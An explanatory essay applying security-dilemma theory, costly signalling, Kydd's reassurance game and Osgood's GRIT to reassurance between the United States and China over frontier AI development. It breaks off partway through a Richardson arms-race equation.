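# Reassurance Between AI Rivals: Costly Signals and Graduated Reciprocal Steps

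## Why would a rival need reassuring about AI?

In international relations, reassurance is action a state takes to make a rival more confident that the state wants only to be safe. It matters because states have no higher authority to protect them or enforce their agreements. Each must guess at the others' intentions, and arms itself in case it guesses wrong. The same problem now arises with AI. Companies in the United States and China are building increasingly capable AI models, and neither government can be sure what the other would do with a large lead.

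Two older ideas offer a way out of such a position. One is the costly signal, a statement or move that an aggressive state would be less willing to make than a peaceful one. The other is Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, or GRIT, which the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962. In GRIT, one side announces and takes a series of small conciliatory steps and invites the other to respond in kind. Both ideas address what political scientists call the security dilemma.

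### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, what one state does to feel safe makes another feel less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account, with the British navy as one example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any such fleet could also raid a foreign coast or cut off a foreign colony, so it threatened other states whatever Britain intended. States have few precautions like window bars, which protect a household without threatening its neighbours.

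An AI version needs only two states, A and B, each home to companies working on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Both governments worry that the models are improving faster than anyone is learning to control them, and both would like pacing, a deliberate slowing of that improvement without a halt. But each fears that if it slows alone, the other will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. The numbers below, invented for illustration, show how A might rate the four possible outcomes.

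| Outcome | Value to A if A is security-seeking | Value to A if A is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 1 | 1 |
| A races, B paces | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| A paces, B races | −2 | −2 |

A security-seeking state arms only out of fear and prefers mutual restraint to exploiting its rival. A greedy state would exploit its rival's restraint even if it felt safe, so it races whatever it expects its rival to do. The security-seeking column has the same order of preferences as Rousseau's Stag Hunt, which Jervis used as his model. In the Stag Hunt, the hunters eat best if they all stay at their posts, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay leaves to chase a rabbit.

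Suppose A is security-seeking and puts the probability that B will pace at *p*. Pacing is then worth *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2, to A, and racing is worth 0.5*p*. Pacing is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 0.8. A government that prefers restraint will therefore race even if it thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that its rival will show restraint. B makes the same calculation about A, and each must also account for the other's doubts, because a B that distrusts A will race even if it prefers restraint.

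Jervis held that the fear of being exploited, the −2 in the table, drives the dilemma more than anything else. If the loss from pacing alone were only −0.5, A would pace at any *p* above one half, but if it were −10, *p* would have to be above 95 per cent. Talk of a decisive advantage pushes A towards the second case. It is doubtful that AI could confer such an advantage, because the leader would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack, including a nuclear one, to a bearable level (Patell and Guest, 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*). But A's choice depends on what A believes, and Patell and Guest expect the threat to weigh more with national security officials as AI progresses, even if its technical feasibility stays uncertain.

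### How fear turns into a spiral

When a state acts out of fear, its rival treats the act as evidence of a threat. Suppose state A buys more chips because it is afraid. State B sees the chips without knowing why A bought them, so it buys more of its own. A then takes B's purchase as proof that it was right to worry. Jervis called this the spiral model. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) describes the security dilemma as the model's rational foundation, which means that two rational governments can get into a spiral without either misreading the facts.

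Misreading makes things worse, because a state that is sure everyone knows it is harmless will treat any objection to its arms as a sign of the objector's guilt. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that any nation claiming to be the target of the NATO treaty should recall the biblical line that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Jervis also found a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border. It covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but left out the case in which neither did.

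Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, sees the start of such a cycle in AI. Xiao is based at a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model, Kimi K3, that came close to the American frontier. Debate grew in Washington over whether Chinese firms had trained their models on the outputs of American ones, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of double standards. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, and Alibaba banned the use of Claude inside the company. These events fit the pattern of a spiral, but they do not establish what drove either side, since commercial motives could explain several of them as well as fear does.

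Some writers deny that there is an AI race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI has no finish line and that its methods leak so quickly that a leader's progress often helps its competitors advance too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Both also warn that American talk of a race could provoke a real one, in which case a rival would still need reassuring.

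### The rivals and their companies

In late 2026 the main rivals are the United States and China, which Xiao calls "the world's two leading AI powers". Private companies build most of their AI models: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba in China. But a rival government still has reasons to treat these companies' actions as the state's. Patell and Guest give three in the American case. First, the government can buy what the companies make, and the Pentagon has already given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million. Second, the government may draw closer to the companies later. Third, foreigners may believe in close ties that do not exist. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to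 American state power.

The companies sometimes encourage this reading. Testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) said that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first, and noted that Anthropic refuses service to firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from China. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* traces some American unease to Beijing's official language of "military-civil fusion", which presents civilian technology as a means of eroding the American edge. Each government may therefore doubt a reassuring step by the other if the other country's companies appear to be doing the opposite.

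### Why the two kinds of state look alike

Theorists use a state's "type" to mean whether it is security-seeking or greedy. A rival cannot observe this directly, and conduct is a poor guide to it. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, observed that the same hostile acts can come from the hope of gain or the fear of loss. He added that if behaviour settled the matter, states would recognise a security dilemma when they were in one. Even with the archives, historians still disagree about the First World War.

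A state's weapons can sometimes reveal whether it is peaceful or aggressive. In his 1978 article, Jervis asked whether offensive forces can be told apart from defensive ones, and whether attack or defence has the advantage. If they can be told apart and defence has the advantage, peaceful states can buy fortifications, and a state that buys offensive weapons reveals that it is aggressive. If they look the same and attack has the advantage, peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors. Jervis called this case "doubly dangerous" and thought Europe before 1914 came close to it.

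It is hard to tell from a state's AI programme whether the state is frightened or ambitious. Either kind would buy advanced chips, build data centres, train the largest models it could and keep the results secret. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help its owner repair its own networks or break into someone else's. Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong. It also remains unclear whether AI favours attackers. Rendall and colleagues report warnings that it could help an attacker find submarines or design biological weapons, but also the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures would defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power.

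The two types are also simpler than real governments. Jervis noted in 2001 that a state may expand because it sees no other way to be safe, and that some states remain insecure whatever their neighbours do. If each side feels safe only with the larger army, no arrangement can satisfy both. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, the White House refers to "a race to achieve global dominance". A reader in Beijing cannot tell from the phrase whether the motive is greed or fear. If the United States does need dominance to feel secure, Chinese reassurance would do little good.

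### Why "we mean no harm" is not enough

The obvious remedy is for a peaceful state to say that it is peaceful, and both governments make such statements. According to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in May that the two countries, as leading AI powers, need to work together so that AI contributes to human progress. In July, President Xi Jinping called for AI to always remain under human control.

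Statements like these are cheap talk, because the speaker gives up the same amount, usually nothing, whatever its intentions. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the speaker is security-seeking rather than greedy. Either type of state would certainly profess good intentions, the greedy one in order to put the listener off guard. By Bayes' rule, the chance after hearing the words is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6), which is still 40 per cent. The figure rises only if a greedy state is less likely than a security-seeking one to say or do the thing in question. Signalling theory covers the exact conditions.

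A rival may distrust even a sincere gesture. Jervis wrote in 2001 that in a security dilemma, each side would probably suspect that a friendly move was a trick to make it lower its guard. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, so even a truthful account of a government's intentions today is weak evidence of what the next government will intend.

Words can still be useful where rivals' interests already overlap. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* recalls that planners once expected adversaries to give AI a role in or close to nuclear launch decisions, and finds it striking that the American and Chinese presidents later pledged jointly that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge may steady expectations on that point, but it reveals little about whether either state is greedy, since even a greedy state would not want a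 machine to start a nuclear war.

### Speed and use

A rival may want assurance about two things, and a step that addresses one may not address the other. The first is how fast a state is building AI. Speed worries even a rival that trusts the builder's motives, because a government or company in a hurry may lose control of what it makes. The Institute for Progress cites a July 2026 letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

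The second is how a state would use what it builds. Patell and Guest deal only with this question. By "restraint" they mean that the United States decides not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it has AI that would make doing so easy. They worry that a government expecting the worst might start a preventive war. They do not think it would need complete reassurance, since it may already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States is on course to get one. A moderate rise in its confidence in US restraint, they think, might be enough to keep it from attacking.

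*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, similarly distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. The first would assure major states that AI development will not significantly change the balance of power among them. The second would assure them that, even if the balance does shift, another state's AI will not threaten their sovereignty, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

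A rival can look for evidence of how fast a state is developing AI in its chips, buildings and electricity use, though better algorithms can speed up development with no visible sign. How the state will use AI depends on decisions that nobody has yet made. A state that slows down to reassure its rival gives up some of its lead. If it instead promises restraint in how it uses AI, it can keep its lead, but it asks its rival to accept that lead.

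### Reassurance, deterrence and treaties

Deterrence, reassurance and treaties change different entries in A's sum. Deterrence threatens a rival with loss if it exploits restraint, which lowers the 1.5 that tempts a greedy state. It can backfire against a frightened state, because threats confirm its fear. Reassurance raises *p*, the rival's estimate that its own restraint will be met with restraint. Reassuring a greedy state, however, can be dangerous. British governments in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what had caused the First World War, and Jervis judged that this policy "helped destroy Europe". Choosing between deterrence and reassurance is difficult because nobody can see which type a rival is.

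In a treaty, each side accepts obligations in exchange for the other's. Treaties usually include verification, which lets each side check that the other has taken a promised step and is keeping to it. Discovering cheating early gives the honest party time to respond, which shrinks its loss (the −2). Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust. In a statement quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic says that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped.

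As Wagman argues, verification can replace much of the trust that a treaty would otherwise need, but states must still agree to inspections and accept the risk that they miss something. A commentary published by China-US Focus reports that many in China think formal cooperation on sensitive technology carries more risk than benefit at the present level of distrust. Reassurance can help at this earlier stage because a state can begin it alone, before any treaty text exists. Jervis thought that inspection eases the dilemma when each side will cooperate if it expects the other to, and that splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones limits what either side can lose at each stage. Xiao writes that the main obstacles facing the official AI dialogue, which the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to open, are political rather than technical, and that progress will probably require a minimum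 of mutual confidence.

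## When is a costly step good evidence of benign intent?

A costly step is good evidence of benign intent when a greedy state would be much less likely to take it than a security-seeking one. A large sacrifice does not guarantee this, because a greedy state may gladly give up a great deal to be trusted. Even a modest sacrifice can be convincing if it gives up something that only a greedy state would miss. How convincing the step has to be depends on how much the other side would lose if it trusted a greedy state by mistake.

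### How sure does the other side need to be?

Suppose one state, the receiver, is deciding whether to cooperate with another, the sender. If the sender is security-seeking, the receiver gains 4 by cooperating. If the sender is greedy, it exploits the receiver, which loses 6. Refusing yields 0. (Numbers in this section are illustrative unless a source is named.) If the receiver thinks the sender is security-seeking with probability *p*, its expected gain from cooperating is 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 6, so it needs a *p* of at least 0.6 to cooperate.

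Now suppose the receiver starts with a *p* of only 0.4, so it expects 40 of every 100 such senders to be security-seeking and 60 to be greedy. The sender then takes a costly step that all 40 security-seeking states would take. If 20 greedy states would also take it, 40 of the 60 states taking the step are security-seeking, and *p* rises to 0.67. If 30 greedy states would take it, *p* rises only to 0.57, which is not enough. The step is enough only if at most 26.7 of the 60 greedy states, or 4 in 9, would take it. A step can therefore reassure the receiver even if many greedy states would imitate it.

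The limit is tighter when the receiver starts out more suspicious. From a *p* of 0.1, the step works only if at most 2 in 27 greedy states (about 7 per cent) would take it. The limit is also tighter when fear holds back some security-seeking states. If only half of them would take the step, then from a *p* of 0.4 it works only if at most 2 in 9 greedy states would take it. In that case the receiver learns rather little from a state's failure to act, and *p* falls only from 0.4 to 0.3. If every security-seeking state were willing to act, inaction would prove that the sender was greedy.

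### Jervis and Glaser on giving up the means of attack

Jervis looked for this kind of evidence in a state's choice between offensive and defensive weapons. When the two can be told apart, he added, peaceful states also get a warning, because an aggressor must first build offensive weapons. The Washington naval agreements of 1922 came close to what he had in mind. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. As a result, Japan's fleet was too small to beat the American fleet except near Japan, and the American fleet had no protected bases from which to attack Japan.

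Buying defences is weaker evidence of benign intent than giving up the means of attack, because an aggressor wants defences too. As Jervis put it, "Criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests." In 1936 the German foreign minister expected the countries of Central Europe to change their foreign policies once Hitler's line of forts was finished, because France could then no longer enter Germany to help them.

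The political scientist Charles Glaser (1994, 2010) built on this reasoning. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, list the signals that he and others proposed: cutting military spending, passing up easy opportunities to expand, and investing mainly in defensive technology. Each is a greater sacrifice for an expansionist state than for a peaceful one, because it limits the state's ability to attack.

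Glaser and other optimists also argued that refusing to cooperate is itself risky, because it can start an arms race with a state that meant no harm. If refusal leads to an arms race with a payoff of −2 for the receiver, cooperating is the better choice when 10*p* − 6 is greater than −2. This lowers the threshold for *p* from 0.6 to 0.4.

These signals depend on a capability that an aggressor needs and a peaceful state can do without. Such a capability is hard to find in AI because both kinds of state want the same chips and data centres. A more general account would have to explain how a step can distinguish the two kinds even when both want the same capabilities.

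### Kydd's reassurance game

The political scientist Andrew Kydd set out a formal theory of reassurance through costly signals in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), followed by a book in 2005. Yoder and Haynes later tested a version of the model in a laboratory, with payoffs simple enough to work through by hand.

The game has two players. Each knows whether it is security-seeking or greedy but does not know the other's type. Both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and each receives one of these payoffs:

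| Outcome for the player | If it is security-seeking | If it is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Being exploited hurts both types equally. They differ only in how they value the two outcomes in which the other player cooperates.

Kydd uses "trust" for the probability, *t*, that the other player is security-seeking. For simplicity, both players here start with the same *t*. If they play only once, a greedy player always defects. A security-seeking player that expects others like it to cooperate gets an average of 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating and *t* from defecting, so it cooperates only if *t* is at least 0.5. When *t* is 0.4, two security-seeking players both defect and get nothing, though each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

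Kydd's remedy is to play the game twice. In the first round, every payoff is multiplied by a number α, so if α is 0.5, that round matters half as much as the second. The players make their first moves, see what the other did, revise their trust and then play again at full stakes. This resembles a small agreement that comes before a large one.

Suppose security-seeking players cooperate in the first round and greedy players defect. The first move then reveals each player's type. Two security-seeking players can cooperate again in the second round, earning 2 each, and everyone else defects. This pattern lasts only if neither type would do better by copying the other.

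Cooperating in the first round always lowers a greedy player's payoff by α. It gets α instead of 2α against a player that cooperates, and −α instead of 0 against one that defects. In return, it may be mistaken for a security-seeking player and be able to exploit the other in the second round. That is worth 2, but only if the other is security-seeking, so its expected value is 2*t*. Mimicry is worthwhile when 2*t* is greater than α.

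A security-seeking player faces a smaller expected cost. It prefers mutual cooperation to exploitation, so it gains α by cooperating if the other player also cooperates, and loses α only if the other defects. Its expected cost is therefore α(1 − *t*) − α*t*, or α(1 − 2*t*). The prize is again worth 2*t*, this time because successful reassurance leads to mutual cooperation in the second round.

The first round separates the two types when the prize is large enough to repay the security-seeking player and too small to repay the greedy one. That happens when α lies between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*):

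| Initial trust (*t*) | Smallest first-round stakes that work (α) | Largest first-round stakes that work (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0204 |

If the first-round stakes are too high, security-seeking players are afraid to cooperate and everyone defects in both rounds. If they are too low, greedy players sometimes cooperate to exploit the other side later. When trust starts above one half and the first-round stakes are low, every greedy player does this, so first-round cooperation doesn't help distinguish greedy players from security-seeking ones.

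Kydd's central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In the example, the step has an expected cost of α(1 − 2*t*) for a trustworthy player and a cost of α for an untrustworthy one. A security-seeking state risks a loss by taking the step, but loses nothing if the other state is also security-seeking. In his 2005 book, quoted by Yoder and Haynes, Kydd concluded that security-seeking states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with" if they start with small enough stakes.

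The table supports him, but it also shows that the range of workable stakes is narrow when trust is very low. At a *t* of 0.4, the largest workable stakes are five times the smallest. At 0.1 they are only a quarter larger, and at 0.01 about 2 per cent larger. No government could judge the importance of an agreement that finely. In the laboratory, Yoder and Haynes found that low initial trust made cooperation between security-seeking players less common, contrary to the model.

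Kydd's game also has an outcome in which both players defect throughout, however much they trust each other, because each expects the other to defect. Kydd set this outcome aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other enough to do better. His result shows that wary states can reassure each other, but not that they will try.

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd argued that seeing two states in conflict should make an observer more inclined to think they are untrustworthy. He also argued that most Cold War mistrust was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. But he regarded Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War as a case of successful reassurance.

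### Why an expensive gesture can fail

In Kydd's game, the same act costs the two types different amounts. A sunk cost, in its simplest form, is the same for both types, because the sender pays it at once and cannot recover it, whatever it does later. If a government burned a pile of money to show its good faith, it would lose the same amount whether or not it was sincere.

Suppose that winning the receiver's trust is worth 5 to a security-seeking sender and 8 to a greedy one, perhaps because the greedy sender also plans to exploit that trust. If the gesture costs either sender 6, the security-seeking sender would lose 1 and declines, while the greedy sender would gain 2 and goes ahead. A receiver that took the costly gesture as proof of sincerity would then trust the greedy sender.

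As long as both types face the same cost and the greedy sender values trust more, no cost will lead only the security-seeking sender to take the step. At a cost of 4, both types take it and the receiver learns nothing, while at 9 neither type takes it.

A step that costs the security-seeking sender 3 and the greedy sender 9 separates them, because the first still gains 2 overall while the second loses 1. Scrapping landing craft could separate them in this way if a peaceful state would lose only some insurance, while a greedy one would have to give up a planned invasion. The scrapped craft are also a sunk cost, so a sunk cost can distinguish the two types when what the state gives up matters more to an aggressor.

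Whether a step is good evidence therefore depends partly on what a greedy state would do with the trust it won. A greedy state that would only be spared an arms race may value trust no more than a peaceful state does. But if trust would let it catch a rival unprepared, it could gain a great deal, and the step would then have to hurt a greedy state much more than a peaceful one to be good evidence of benign intent.

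### Four ways for a signal to be costly

Costs also differ in when a state incurs them and whether they depend on its later conduct. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) uses these two distinctions to extend James Fearon's earlier work, which described only sunk costs and tied hands.

| | The state pays however it behaves later | What the state pays depends on whether it keeps its word |
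|---|---|---|
| The state pays when it signals | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| The state pays later | Installment cost | Tied-hands cost |

Quek's examples come from military threats and commitments to allies. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country, the money spent on construction is a sunk cost. The installment costs are the expense of running the base, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for one NATO base, and the risk of an accident there. A state may stop incurring installment costs, so a rival that relies on them has to judge whether they will continue.

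A reducible cost is one that a state bears immediately but can at least partly recover by doing what it said it would do. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel at the Guantanamo base. This was a burden at the time but would have reduced the cost of a war over Cuba, so it made the threat to fight one more credible.

A state bears a tied-hands cost only if it goes back on its word. One such cost is an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home or abroad for breaking a public commitment. Fearon's example was President Clinton's military mobilisation against Haiti, which Fearon thought had created large audience costs.

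Quek then tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults. They read about an imaginary country that threatened war over territory and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only when high, while reducible costs did so even when low. The experiment was about threats, and people may judge promises of restraint differently.

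For reassurance, the two kinds of cost that depend on later conduct have a clear advantage. Suppose the earlier senders, which value trust at 5 and 8, must each leave a deposit of 9. The deposit is a reducible cost because a sender gets it back by keeping its promise. The security-seeking sender does so and keeps the full 5. A greedy sender that breaks the promise gains 8 but loses 9. A public pledge that a leader would lose 9 by breaking has the same effect through tied hands, and it requires no payment in advance.

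Both devices depend on someone noticing the breach. If the chance of discovery is only one half, the greedy sender expects to lose 4.5 and gain 8, so it will still make the pledge. Deterring it would take about an 89 per cent chance of discovery. A greedy sender might also keep its promise while the deposit is at stake. The deposit would then restrain the sender without revealing its type, and the rival would have little reason to trust it once the arrangement ended.

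### What a government does at home

All of these steps have been moves in foreign or military policy, where a peaceful state risks being exploited. Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* summarises an argument by the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors that domestic policies are often more useful than steps such as arms reductions for building trust between rivals. A domestic policy can give evidence of a state's intentions abroad without exposing the state to a rival that may not deserve its trust.

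The reasoning builds on Kydd's game. A state that reforms its land laws gets much the same benefit whatever its rival does, a property McManus and her coauthors call independence. Army cuts lack this property because they leave a state worse off if its rival does not follow. If a policy is independent enough, a security-seeking state that wants the reform will carry it out however little it trusts its rival, so the stakes no longer have to fall within a narrow range. A greedy state that refuses also cannot plausibly say that it was afraid of being cheated.

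The policy must also be connected with what the state wants abroad. Many domestic choices, such as speed limits, are unrelated to foreign aims. A reassuring policy does not have to be liberal. When army officers seized power in South Korea in May 1961, American intelligence could not rule out that their leader, Park Chung-hee, was a Communist agent, because he had once had Communist ties. Washington held back its support at first. Park's government then cracked down on Communists and pushed through economic reforms, and by October the American ambassador was reporting that it "offers much hope". Kennedy received Park at the White House before the end of the year.

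This case is weaker evidence about rivals than about allies. South Korea depended on the United States, and Park wanted American support, so even a government with other aims would have had some reason to feign anti-Communism. McManus and her coauthors use the Soviet domestic reforms of the late 1980s as their example involving two rivals.

The link between domestic and foreign aims is usually loose, so a single domestic reform is limited evidence of benign intent. Suppose 80 per cent of security-seeking states would adopt a certain reform, and so would 40 per cent of greedy ones. A receiver that began with a *p* of 0.4 would move to 0.57 on seeing the reform, just short of the 0.6 it needs. A small gesture abroad could then convince the receiver, although it would have failed by itself. If every security-seeking state would make the gesture, it would suffice even if 8 in 9 greedy states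 made it too, provided that the reform and the gesture are independent within each type.

Domestic conduct can also show that a leader is resolved, meaning willing to bear the costs of a fight. This is less reassuring to a rival, because it doesn't show whether the leader is greedy. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, which McManus wrote earlier with Goldfien and Joseph, found that a choice at home can affect a leader's reputation for resolve as much as having fought in an earlier crisis, if its costs resemble those of war and the leader cares enough about it. One of its examples is President Reagan's dismissal of 11,345 striking air traffic controllers in 1981.

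### Can a rival's intentions be known at all?

Offensive realists, who hold that states must compete for power because no authority stands above them, doubt that costly steps can show benign intent. Yoder and Haynes name John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato among them. In *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato (2021) argues that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that their peers are benign, because the information they need is extraordinarily hard to get. He applies this even to periods usually remembered for mutual trust, such as relations between Germany and Russia under Bismarck and between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906.

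Offensive realists object partly that the conditions for a credible signal rarely if ever arise. They argue that a convincing step is too dangerous for a peaceful state to take when states are frightened, and that when states are safe enough to take it, a greedy state can take it too and wait for a better moment to strike.

*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) replies to an earlier article in which Rosato called the intentions of great powers inscrutable. Kydd's model provides the main answer to the problem that signals are either too dangerous to send or too easy for greedy states to copy. Because only greedy states gain from exploiting others, there is always some level of stakes at which security-seeking states will take the risk and greedy ones will not. This refutes the claim that signals separating the two cannot exist, but it is a much weaker answer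 to the claim that they are rare in practice, because when trust is low, the range of stakes that works is too narrow for anyone to aim at.

Offensive realists also hold that a prudent state must assume the worst because a mistake could be fatal. Glaser and Kydd reply that a rational state cannot ignore information. In the opening example, a receiver that is 95 per cent sure the sender is not greedy expects to gain 3.5 by cooperating, and it gives up that gain if it acts as though the sender were certainly greedy. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is "demonstrably incoherent" as a theory of rational states. A formal model published by Acharya and Ramsay in 2013 seems to support the offensive realists, but Yoder and Haynes point out that the states in it can talk but cannot send costly signals.

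The reply refutes a rule of always assuming the worst, but extreme caution can still be rational when the possible loss is extreme, as it might be if a rival gained a decisive lead in AI. If the receiver stood to lose 600 instead of 6, it would need to be more than 99 per cent sure before cooperating, and few signals could raise its confidence that far from a *p* of 0.4. Yoder and Haynes also allow that offensive realism may describe how people behave, even if it doesn't describe how rational states should behave. Their laboratory subjects cooperated less than the model predicted.

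The hardest objection to answer is that intentions change, if only because leaders do. In Kydd's game each player's type stays the same in both rounds, so the model cannot resolve it. Suppose a step has raised *p*, the probability that a state is security-seeking, to 0.9, and that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a security-seeking state turns greedy. With no further evidence, *p* would fall below 0.6 in the eighth year.

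A state can slow this decline by repeating its signals and by choosing steps that take a long time to undo. If it has destroyed forces that would take two years to rebuild, and its rival could see the rebuilding start, then a new leader with worse intentions could not act on them at once. The rival would still be uncertain about the distant future, but it would have two years to respond.

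## How does Osgood's scheme of graduated steps work?

GRIT replaces one large sacrifice with a long series of steps, each small enough not to endanger the state that takes it. Osgood set out the scheme in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* and was still restating its rules two decades later.

Osgood modeled his scheme on the arms race, in which each government acts without waiting for an agreement, provokes a response and then goes a little further. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), he argued that states could use the same process to reduce tension if one of them began with conciliatory acts instead of threatening ones.

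### Why rivals explain away friendly acts

The players in Kydd's game revise their trust correctly when they see new evidence. Osgood doubted that frightened people do this. He thought people prefer a consistent picture of the world, so if "we" are kind and fair, "they" must be cruel and unfair. This habit, which he called psycho-logic, leads people to approve when their own side sends troops to a country bordering an enemy and to condemn the enemy for doing the same. It also makes good news hard to believe. Osgood recalled that many Americans in the 1960s could not accept that the Soviet Union and China had become enemies, and suspected a Communist trick.

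Stress makes the problem worse. As anxiety rises, Osgood wrote, people fall back on their strongest habits, so leaders become less inventive just when they need a new way out. Anxious leaders can easily dismiss a single friendly act as a trick, even one that required a real sacrifice. Most of Osgood's rules are meant to produce a long series of such acts, which is harder to dismiss.

### The rules

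A government starts by announcing a complete change of policy. Osgood thought it could not mix threats with promises, because people react to threats with aggression and to promises with conciliation, and using both makes each less believable. He wanted the government to control its conciliatory policy as tightly as it would control a war, so that no stray hostile act would contradict it.

The government then announces each step some time before taking it, as part of the declared policy. Advance notice makes the step less alarming and helps the rival interpret it. The first step must not be large or sudden, because the rival might see it as a loss of confidence and become more aggressive. In passages of the 1962 book quoted by the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), Osgood added that the rival should not be able to predict the field, place or time of a step before the announcement.

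The government carries out each announced step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything in return. Osgood considered this the best evidence of sincerity a state could give. The government also keeps taking steps for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing. Osgood compared this to pounding a nail, in which each blow adds to the pressure although none achieves much by itself.

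Each announcement invites the rival to reciprocate but does not specify how. Osgood thought that a precise demand would imply a threat of retaliation. Bunn (2023) points out in *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* that a suspicious rival would also probably see such a demand as excessive. Osgood expected that reciprocating voluntarily would soften the rival's attitude more than anything the first state did.

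The steps should be as easy to check and as hard to misread as possible. Rivals keep secrets because they are suspicious, and Osgood hoped that small steps with an obvious meaning would gradually reduce their resistance to inspection. The steps should also vary in kind and place. His 1962 list included cultural, scientific, economic, political and legal initiatives as well as disarmament. A state that spreads out its concessions avoids becoming weak in any one area, and its rival does not feel pushed repeatedly on the same point.

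No step may remove the state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack or to meet a conventional one. Osgood thought a nuclear deterrent made a state secure enough to take limited risks, though he wanted the state to keep only the minimum that deterrence required. GRIT is therefore not unilateral disarmament, a term the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz used in *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965) for the rapid dismantling of a state's whole military establishment, or at least its nuclear arsenal, whatever the other side does.

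If the rival takes advantage, the government makes what Osgood called a measured response. According to Bunn, the response should be strong enough to show that the new policy is not weakness, but not so strong that it rules out further progress. Sarah Bidgood, a nuclear nonproliferation researcher, notes that Osgood's 1980 list of rules puts much more emphasis on protecting the state if its rival defects.

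If the rival reciprocates, the government can take a larger risk in its next step. If not, it continues with steps of about the same size. Osgood said that the risk in GRIT therefore "comes in small packages".

Small steps can still add up. If each step gives up one unit of military advantage, for example, a state that takes ten steps without a reply has given up ten units. Varying the steps spreads this loss but does not remove it. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Bunn described the steps as reversible, so that a state could undo them without major loss if the rival did not respond. That gives a way out to a state that persists without an answer, as the Soviet Union did with its nuclear test moratorium of 1985. But a rival may be less impressed by a step that the other side can easily undo.

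### Tit-for-tat, bargaining and the single large signal

A state playing tit-for-tat does whatever its rival did last. Two such states can sustain cooperation once it starts, but they can also stay hostile indefinitely, each returning the other's last unfriendly act. *Escalation and Deescalation*, a textbook chapter by Otomar Bartos and Paul Wehr, gives the Sicilian vendetta as an example. Some versions of tit-for-tat therefore include an occasional unearned conciliatory move. Such moves are the core of GRIT. A state using GRIT begins with them and repeats them even when its rival has not reciprocated.

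A pair of equations in the chapter, adapted from Lewis Fry Richardson's work on arms races, helps to show why repetition matters. Let *P* and *O* stand for how coercively two opponents are behaving towards each other. Their behaviour changes over time as follows:

d*P*/d*t* = *rO* − *uP* + *h*

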